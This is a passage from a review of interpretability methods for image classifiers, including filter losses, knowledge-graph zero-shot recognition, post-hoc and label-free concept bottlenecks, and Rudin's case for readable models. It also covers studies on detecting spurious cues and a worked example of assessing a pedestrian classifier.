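Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the template's peak, and $\tau$ is a small constant. On an 8-by-8 map, the template is $\tau$ at its peak, $\tau/2$ one step away, $0$ two steps away, and $-\tau$ four or more steps away.

The program measures how well a map fits a template by multiplying each activation by the template's value at that position and adding the products. Suppose a filter outputs 4 on a cat's head and 4 on a paw five steps away. The fit with the template for the head is $4\tau-4\tau=0$. Without the paw, it would be $4\tau$, so training favours a filter that ignores the paw. Another template is $-\tau$ everywhere and applies to images of other animals, so any activation on a dog worsens the fit.

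The full loss is the negative *mutual information* between feature maps and templates, so it is lowest when each map clearly belongs to one template. The network also uses the best-fitting template as a mask to remove activations far from the peak before they reach later layers.

The part score below is the share of images on which a filter's active region overlaps its best-matching part with an IoU above 0.2, averaged over filters. The scores come from the networks that each recognise one kind of animal. VGG-M and VGG-S are shallower relatives of VGG-16.

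| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, filter loss | Accuracy on one animal, ordinary | Accuracy on one animal, filter loss | Accuracy on six animals, ordinary | Accuracy on six animals, filter loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 98.7% | 95.4% | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| VGG-M | 0.36 | 0.71 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 81.9% | 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 0.26 | 0.39 | 97.7% | 95.5% | 78.2% | 86.1% |

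With the filter loss, accuracy fell by two or three percentage points when the network separated one animal from everything else, but rose when it classified six animals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training make the rest easier to learn. The modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may account for some of the improvement.

The part scores have a weakness too, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them after applying the mask, which would hide any remaining response to the paw. The loss also doesn't require the peak to fall on the same part every time. A filter could peak on the head in one photograph and on a paw in the next, and still fit a template in both.

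Location instability is a better test of this because it tracks the highest peak across photographs. For VGG-16 on birds, it fell from 0.137 to 0.076, which is good evidence that the filters became more consistent.

The filters still have no names after training, so someone has to name them by inspection or run a labelling method. Many responded to animals' heads. Zhang and Zhu class the filter loss as a method for *learning* interpretable networks, which they separate from methods for understanding trained ones.

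### Classifiers predicted from a knowledge graph

An okapi is a four-legged animal with zebra stripes, a brown body and a deer-like face. A person who has read this can probably pick one out in a zoo. In *Zero-shot Recognition via Semantic Embeddings and Knowledge Graphs*, Wang, Ye and Gupta (2018) try to give an image classifier the same ability to recognise classes without any training images of them, which is called *zero-shot recognition*.

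The last layer of an ordinary classifier has a list of weights for each class, and the class's score is the weighted sum of the image's features. Wang and colleagues keep the image network fixed and train a second network to predict these lists. It works on a *knowledge graph*, whose nodes are categories and whose links are known relationships between them. Each node starts with a *word embedding*, a list of 300 numbers that summarises how people use the category's name in text. Six layers then mix information between linked nodes and output a list of weights for each node's class. The second network learns to match the real weights for familiar classes, then predicts weights for the others.

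Liu and Xu give the formula for one layer:

$$H^{l+1}=\sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{l}W^{l}\big)$$

$H^l$ holds one list of numbers per node, $W^l$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU. $\tilde A$ records the links, including one from each node to itself, and $\tilde D$ records how many links each node has. In their five-node example, node 1 has links to nodes 2, 3 and 4, node 3 also has a link to node 4, and node 4 has one to node 5:

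$$\tilde A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1&0\\1&1&0&0&0\\1&0&1&1&0\\1&0&1&1&1\\0&0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The row totals are 4, 2, 3, 4 and 2. Node $j$ contributes to node $i$ with a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the product of their totals. Before the trained weights and $\sigma$, node 1 therefore becomes

$$\frac{h_1}{\sqrt{4\cdot4}}+\frac{h_2}{\sqrt{4\cdot2}}+\frac{h_3}{\sqrt{4\cdot3}}+\frac{h_4}{\sqrt{4\cdot4}}\approx0.25h_1+0.35h_2+0.29h_3+0.25h_4$$

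Node 2 gets the most weight because it has the fewest links. Node 5 contributes nothing to node 1 yet, but its information has reached node 4. If the next layer only repeated the mixing, node 1 would receive $0.25\times0.35\approx0.09$ of $h_5$.

The system's first choice was right for 18.5 per cent of images from about 1,500 classes closely related to the 1,000 familiar ones, compared with 12.5 per cent for the best earlier method with the same image network. On all the unfamiliar ImageNet classes, it was right for only 1.7 per cent, about the same as the earlier method. The system also often chose a familiar class wrongly when it had the option. With a better image network, it was right for 19.8 per cent of images from the closely related classes, but only 9.7 per cent when the 1,000 familiar classes were also possible answers.

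A separate experiment with 88 unfamiliar classes showed that the graph matters. The system got 10.8 per cent right with the real graph and 1.0 per cent with random links, while guessing would get about 1.1 per cent.

The nodes and links have meanings that people can read because they come from a knowledge base, but the word embeddings, the trained weights, the lists in the middle layers and the predicted classifiers have no such meanings. Liu and Xu say that a semantic space learned by a machine becomes incomprehensible to humans. After six rounds of mixing, the graph alone also doesn't show how much the okapi's classifier depends on its link with the zebra, though someone could delete that link and see how the classifier changes. Wang and colleagues present the system as a way to recognise new classes, which seems a better description than "interpretable network".

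### Fitting concepts onto a trained network

A standard concept bottleneck needs concept labels on its training images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by converting a network that somebody has already trained. They keep everything up to the last layer, which they call the *backbone*, and find a direction $c_i$ in its activations $f(x)$ for each concept. The directions are Been Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors, fitted to 50 pairs of images that can come from another dataset. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, CLIP can produce a direction from the concept's name alone. The score for concept $i$ is

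$$s_i=\frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}$$

and a new final layer, with most of its weights at or near zero, predicts the class from these scores.

The conversion can lose information. Suppose the backbone outputs two numbers and the only concept has the direction (1, 1). Photographs with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 2, so the converted network gives them the same output, although the original could give them different ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid version with a *residual* predictor, which uses $f(x)$ directly to correct the concept layer's errors.

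The table gives accuracy for everyday objects and birds, and AUC for skin lesions.

| Task | Original | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 everyday classes | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 everyday classes | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

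Eight concepts were roughly enough to match the original on HAM10000 but not on ISIC, where the AUC fell by 0.085. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, however, write that eight are enough on both skin datasets.

On CIFAR-100, the residual recovers 16 of the 18 percentage points that the concepts lose, but none of that recovery comes from named concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual changes the prediction only when the concepts get it wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the drawback as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck. Steerling-8B's remainder involves the same compromise.

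Conversion has a practical advantage over labelling because a user can edit the result. If a network recognises wine glasses partly by the dining table underneath, the user can set the weight from "table" to "wine glass" to zero, which changes the network's behaviour on every photograph. With the hybrid version, though, the residual could still use the table.

### Concepts without any labelled images

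Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the idea to any backbone without labelled concept images:

1. *List.* Ask GPT-3 for the important features of each class, things often seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. Remove concepts that are too long, too close to a class name or too similar to one another, or that don't seem to appear in the training images.
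2. *Compare.* Record the backbone's activations on every training image, and use CLIP to score how well each image matches each concept.
3. *Project.* Train a new layer so that each unit's activations follow CLIP's scores for one concept. Drop any unit whose similarity to those scores is below 0.45 on new images.
4. *Predict.* Train a final layer with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

The similarity in step 3 is the cosine between the unit's activations $q$ and CLIP's scores $p$ over all images, after standardising both and cubing every value:

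$$\text{sim}(p,q)=\frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot\bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert\bar q^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert\bar p^{\,3}\rVert}$$

Cubing turns a value three standard deviations above average into 27 but leaves a value of 1 unchanged, so the strongest examples largely determine the result. A unit can pass the cut-off even if it doesn't follow its concept at moderate activations. Labels based on exemplars have the same weakness.

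| Dataset | Original | Original with a sparse final layer | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB birds | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 scenes | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not reduce accuracy, because it is about as accurate as an ordinary network with an equally sparse final layer. But converting a working network lowers its accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.0 percentage points. The paper's comparison with post-hoc bottlenecks also needs care, because it lists 70.5 per cent for the version with labelled concepts on CIFAR-10, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own table lists 77.7 per cent.

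The larger worry is that CLIP is used both to set each unit's target and to check whether the unit has met it. If CLIP gives any photograph of a gull a high score for "yellow beak", the unit can learn to detect gulls and still pass. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a user study, which at least adds human judgement.

Papers from 2026 still report these problems. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) notes that label-free bottlenecks remain less accurate than standard image models, and that CLIP's concept labels can be unreliable for individual images. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) criticizes the 2023 method for working at a single level of abstraction, so that one layer can contain concepts as different as "beak" and "animal".

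*Concepts from Representations* (2026) works in the reverse order. It extracts concepts from the trained network's activations, has multimodal language models describe and score them, and then rebuilds each image's activations from a selection of them. This should keep the concepts closer to what the network has learned, but the names carry the same risks as other labels written by a language model.

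### Three questions in place of one

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review, defines post-hoc methods as those that do not change the network under analysis. A post-hoc concept bottleneck doesn't quite fit this definition. It keeps the backbone, but the concepts-only version must disagree with the original network on at least 18 per cent of CIFAR-100 images, given the difference in their accuracies. As with a soft decision tree, its weights explain its own answers and not necessarily the original network's.

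The converted network would arguably count as self-interpretable under Ji and colleagues' definition, since it produces an explanation along with each prediction, even though its backbone was trained without any concepts. The distinction "before or after training" therefore combines when the meaning is added with how it affects the network, and it does not indicate whether the meaning is correct.

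A check is more convincing when it uses evidence that wasn't used to assign the meaning. For example, part annotations can expose failures of the filter loss because the loss never uses them. Checking a label-free bottleneck against CLIP's scores, which were used to assign its meanings, would miss CLIP's own mistakes.

| Method | When is the meaning fixed? | Does fixing it change the network? | What checks it? |
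|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | After training | No | Overlap with annotated images |
| Soft decision tree | After training | No, unless the tree replaces it | Agreement with the network on new inputs |
| Tree regularisation | Training favours a small tree, and a program extracts it | Yes | Agreement between tree and network |
| Filter loss | Parts during training, names afterwards | Yes | Annotated parts and location instability |
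| Knowledge-graph recognition | Nodes and links before training | It adds classifiers but keeps the image features | Accuracy on unfamiliar classes, which tests the graph only as a whole |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | After the backbone's training | It replaces the last layer | New images with concept labels, where they exist |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | After the backbone's training | It replaces the last layer | CLIP's scores and human raters |
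| Standard concept bottleneck | Concepts before training, units during it | Yes | Concept labels on new images |
| Algorithm unrolling | Before training | Yes | Comparison of each layer with the algorithm's steps |

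## Labelling afterwards and designing beforehand compared

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes, at least for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Her main target is the practice of explaining one model with a second, simpler one. The argument has four steps:

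1. An explanation of a black box differs from the black box.
2. Where the two differ, the explanation misleads people.
3. Interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes.
4. People making high-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

### Whether explanations have to be wrong

An explanation that gave the same output as the black box for every input would do the same job in a readable form, so nobody would need the black box.

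But an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. "The score never rises when debt rises" could be exactly true of a credit model, but nobody could use that sentence in place of the model. Rudin replies that an explanation may omit the part that matters. In her example, a heat map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as one for a transverse flute. Both maps may correctly show which parts of the photograph the network uses, but they don't help explain why it classified the photograph as a husky.

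How far an explanation differs from the model depends heavily on the method. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) measures this gap with a *glass-box* model, whose exact ranking of its input features can be read directly. For KernelSHAP, a popular explanation method, the rank correlation with the exact ranking rose from 0.72 at 25 samples to 0.87 at 500. Another method, LIME, stayed at about 0.63 however many samples it drew, and the reported overlap means about six of its top ten features were right. A black box has no exact ranking to compare against, so users can't tell how far off an explanation is.

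For the second step, Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. A tenth of the explanations are then wrong, and users who can't tell which ones are wrong have no reason to trust any of them. This overstates the problem for surrogates such as Frosst and Hinton's tree, because anyone can run both models on the same input and see whether the answers differ.

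In her better example, the answers agree. Models that predict re-arrest often use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data she has studied. A rule based on race could therefore predict a model's answers fairly well even if the model never uses race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistakenly concluded that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, depends on race after fitting a linear model to it. An investigator with access to the model could detect such a mistake by changing only the recorded race, but comparing outputs wouldn't reveal it.

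### Whether readable models are as accurate

Much of Rudin's evidence for the third step comes from tables of data with meaningful columns. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent in accuracy. Being able to read the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

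She also gives a theoretical argument. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Many different models can fit a limited amount of data about equally well, so the set is often large, and a large set probably contains a model simple enough to read. This is plausible when the simple model is three rules about re-arrest. It may not hold for photographs, since a million networks could fit a collection of them equally well without any being readable. Rudin presents the argument as a theory and says that simple models may be hard to find.

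For images, she claims only that "some forms of interpretability" need not reduce accuracy, and her example is ProtoPNet. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this more recently in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They compared concept bottlenecks with the networks they were built on, and required short explanations. In the table, an average of five concepts accounts for at least 95 per cent of the contributions to a class's score.

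| Network | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Concepts from a language model, marked by an object detector | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too expensive to run |
| Concepts from the original network | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free method had scored 72.0 per cent on ImageNet in their own tests, which allowed longer explanations, so much of its accuracy evidently depended on that extra length. The most accurate bottleneck still lost between 3.0 and 6.6 percentage points.

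Allowing more concepts narrows the gap, but the extra accuracy may come from leakage. In a control experiment on the birds with ten or more concepts per decision, a bottleneck whose concepts were random words did about as well as one with real concepts. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which bottlenecks can improve at the task by departing from what their concepts mean. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that a bottleneck may also lose accuracy because the task depends on concepts that nobody listed.

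These results don't show that an equally accurate, readable image classifier is impossible. They do show that a buyer can't assume one is available.

Interpretable models can also become too large to read. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on financial decisions, notes that rule lists, trees and additive models get harder to follow as they grow. In one case it mentions, readers see a pruned equation, but the reported model is unpruned. The pruned equation is then a simplified explanation of a larger model, so Rudin's first step applies to it.

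### A rule for high-stakes decisions

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

One objection is that interpretable models can take much more computation and expertise to build. Rudin accepts this, but replies that in high-stakes work a flawed model is worse than the extra effort. She also concedes that applying her rule too broadly could discourage companies from taking part.

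More seriously, the rule doesn't cover cases where the black box is more accurate. Rudin writes that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her examples come from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She does give a reason why a readable model might be worth some loss of accuracy. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who could read the model would know to consider it separately. Her four steps can't settle whether that is worth three percentage points of accuracy, which depends on the decision being made.

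### How much of this applies to unit labels

The first step hardly applies to unit labels, because a label such as "Unit 150 responds to airplanes" isn't a copy of the network. It could be completely true and the network would still be necessary. Tests have found that most labels are inaccurate, but they aren't inaccurate by definition.

The second step does apply, since an engineer who trusts a wrong label may look for a fault in the wrong place. The example of the husky and the flute also applies, because even a correct label leaves out how the rest of the network uses the unit. The third and fourth steps apply to any black box, labelled or not. If an equally accurate readable network exists, the quality of the black box's labels matters much less.

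### What labelling has in its favour

Labelling works on networks that people already use. A hospital can label its classifier without retraining it, and every prediction stays the same. A replacement designed to be interpretable would first have to match the original, and none did in the bottleneck comparison.

Labelling can also find concepts that no designer would have listed. The most accurate bottleneck in the table uses concepts found this way. De Santis and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the original network's activations and had GPT-4.1 name each feature after comparing ten images that activated it with ten that didn't. These concepts outperformed the ones that language models had proposed in advance. Some of the concepts proposed for skin lesions, such as "warm to the touch", were useless for photographs. De Santis and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Schut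 and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

Finding a concept doesn't guarantee that its name is right. De Santis and colleagues call each name a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 mark whether each concept is present in up to 1,000 images and train a new layer on those marks, rather than using the autoencoder's features directly as a bottleneck. Naming and marking cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts, which is affordable at this scale. The method also combines the two routes, because it uses the concepts labelled in one network to design the next.

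Labelling does not reduce a network's accuracy, but it also leaves in place anything harmful the network has learned.

### Physics for one route and pictures for the other

Liu and Xu think that labelling afterwards suits image recognition, which has no physical model to build into a network, and that designing beforehand suits differential equations, which have no semantics for labels to describe.

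The first claim is right about equations but takes too narrow a view of design. ProtoPNet and concept bottlenecks, which both predate the review, give image classifiers a chosen structure without using any physics. Ji and colleagues survey such designs for images, text, graphs and reinforcement learning.

The second claim also seems too strong. In the predator-prey model, the part the network learns is a black box. Liu and Xu describe a method by Rudy and colleagues that fits data by choosing the terms of an equation from a library of candidates. A biologist could apply it to the network's outputs after training and get a readable formula, which they would then have to test like any other label.

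The choice between labelling afterwards and designing beforehand may depend on whether anyone can specify the intermediate steps in advance. Physicists can specify them for a wave, and doctors can specify some of them for a knee X-ray. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, concepts taken from a trained network have so far worked better than lists written beforehand.

### What people can do with each kind of explanation

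In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared both approaches by testing four methods on the same tasks. Grad-CAM draws a heat map for an already trained network. The other three are interpretable by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with stored examples, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and explanations for four possible species, with the species names hidden, and picked the species they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In another task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. Each result comes from 50 people.

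| Method | Meaning added | Correct species picked, when the network was right | Wrong predictions that people believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | After training | 71.2% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | By design | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | By design | 54.5% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | By design | 33.8% | 62.8% |

Grad-CAM was the most helpful method when the network was right, but its users were also the most likely to believe wrong predictions. When the network was wrong, they picked the correct species only 26.4 per cent of the time.

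The BagNet results count most against the design-first route. BagNet's heat maps are faithful by design. The network chooses the species whose map contains the most evidence, so a person can predict its answer by finding the most strongly coloured of the four maps. Participants still had trouble reading them. They predicted BagNet's answer for 50.4 per cent of the photographs it classified correctly and 30.0 per cent of those it got wrong, compared with 69.2 and 53.6 per cent for Grad-CAM.

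The methods explained different networks, and Kim and colleagues simplified ProtoTree so that participants only had to follow its last two decisions. The study therefore compared more than the explanations themselves. It also left out methods like Network Dissection because it focused on helping people judge single predictions.

Mistakes are easier to correct with a bottleneck. In one example from De Santis and colleagues, the network diagnosed a carcinoma because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. However, the researchers already knew the answer, whereas a doctor would have to notice the mistake first.

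Designers may also assume too readily that their explanations are correct. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only interpretable models. When asked how they checked their explanations, some of the nine replied that the model was inherently interpretable. The paper describes this answer as reasonable because such explanations are faithful by construction. But construction guarantees only that the explanation matches the model's calculation, so a unit called "sand" can still carry information about water.

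### Cues that nobody suspected

A *spurious cue* is something in the training images that correlates with the right answer but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Rudin mentions a network that learned to use the word "portable" on chest X-rays, and writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations expose such cues. In sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a tag, stripes or a background blur to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the cue's class. They classed a network as spurious if more than 85 per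 cent of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent did.

They then tried four kinds of heat map, Been Kim and colleagues' test for concept vectors, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew which cue to look for, the heat maps and the concept test could detect the tag and the stripes but didn't reliably detect the blur. The heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in networks that didn't use it.

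An engineer who doesn't know about the cue might only check ordinary images and ordinary concepts. In that situation, the concept test gave similar results for spurious and normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps fail too, but those results are harder to interpret. For three of the four methods, the maps from the two networks had similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity on the paper's scale. So the maps differed, but an engineer couldn't tell from the difference that they should look for a tag. Two normal networks might also differ by this much.

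The study also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for the spurious network:

| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people given both a warning and the concept test rejected the network. Even without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to a neutral 3. That helps somewhat, but a neutral rating wouldn't stop a hospital from using a faulty network.

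Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about cues than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a cue and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. On a dataset of simple shapes, with a small square as the cue, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time with heat maps, 89 per cent with influential images and 72 per cent with concepts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did well even on many images without the square.

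This is good evidence that the information is there. But the classifier learned from examples of networks that relied on the same cue, and somebody had to know about the cue to make those examples. The experiment doesn't show how to find a cue that nobody has thought of.

Unit labels might help here, because a unit labelled "printed text" in an X-ray network would look suspicious even to someone who had never considered tags. Neither study tested this, and it would work only if the images and vocabulary used for labelling included text. A bottleneck is not safe either. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no systematic way to check whether a network learned its concepts as intended, because the step from image to concept "remains a black-box".

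### Checking a driving system's classifier

Suppose a carmaker wants approval for a network that sorts parts of a camera image into pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and background. The carmaker also offers a bottleneck version with 12 concepts. The original recognises 99.5 per cent of pedestrians in the test images and the bottleneck version recognises 96.5 per cent, a drop similar to the one for birds. Out of 10,000 pedestrians, the original misses 50 and the bottleneck version misses 350.

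For the original network, the carmaker can show an assessor a list of unit labels with their scores, and the results of switching units off. Suppose that several units have the label "legs", and that with them switched off the network recognises only 91 per cent of pedestrians but as many vehicles as before. This suggests testing the network on people whose legs are hidden, such as someone standing behind a parked car. Another unit has the label "crosswalk", and switching it off also reduces the number of pedestrians recognised. Perhaps most of the people in the training photographs were on crossings. The labels have helped to identify two possible problems worth investigating, but they don't cover the units that have no label or a poor one, and they can't rule out other problems.

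For the bottleneck, the assessor can see the 12 concept scores behind every decision and how much each one counts. "Crosswalk" isn't one of the concepts, but if the training photographs had the same bias, the "legs" unit could still have learned to respond to the stripes on the road. The assessor can rule this out only by testing the unit on photographs of legs away from crossings and of crossings without people.

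Both networks therefore need much the same test on pedestrians away from crossings, and no label or concept score can replace it. To be 95 per cent confident that a network misses fewer than 1 per cent of these pedestrians, the assessor needs about 300 representative photographs with no misses, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$.

Rudin's rule doesn't apply here, because the two networks aren't equally accurate. The participants in Kim and colleagues' study would probably choose the bottleneck. For high-risk uses, with driving given as an example, they said a network without explanations would have to be 10.9 percentage points more accurate, on average, before they preferred it. But they often believed explanations of wrong predictions, so their preference is a poor guide to which network to use.

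The assessor has better reasons to choose the original, provided it passes the tests based on its labels. If the bottleneck also recognised 99.5 per cent of pedestrians and passed the same tests, it would be the better choice, because engineers investigating a crash could see which concept scores had led to the decision.
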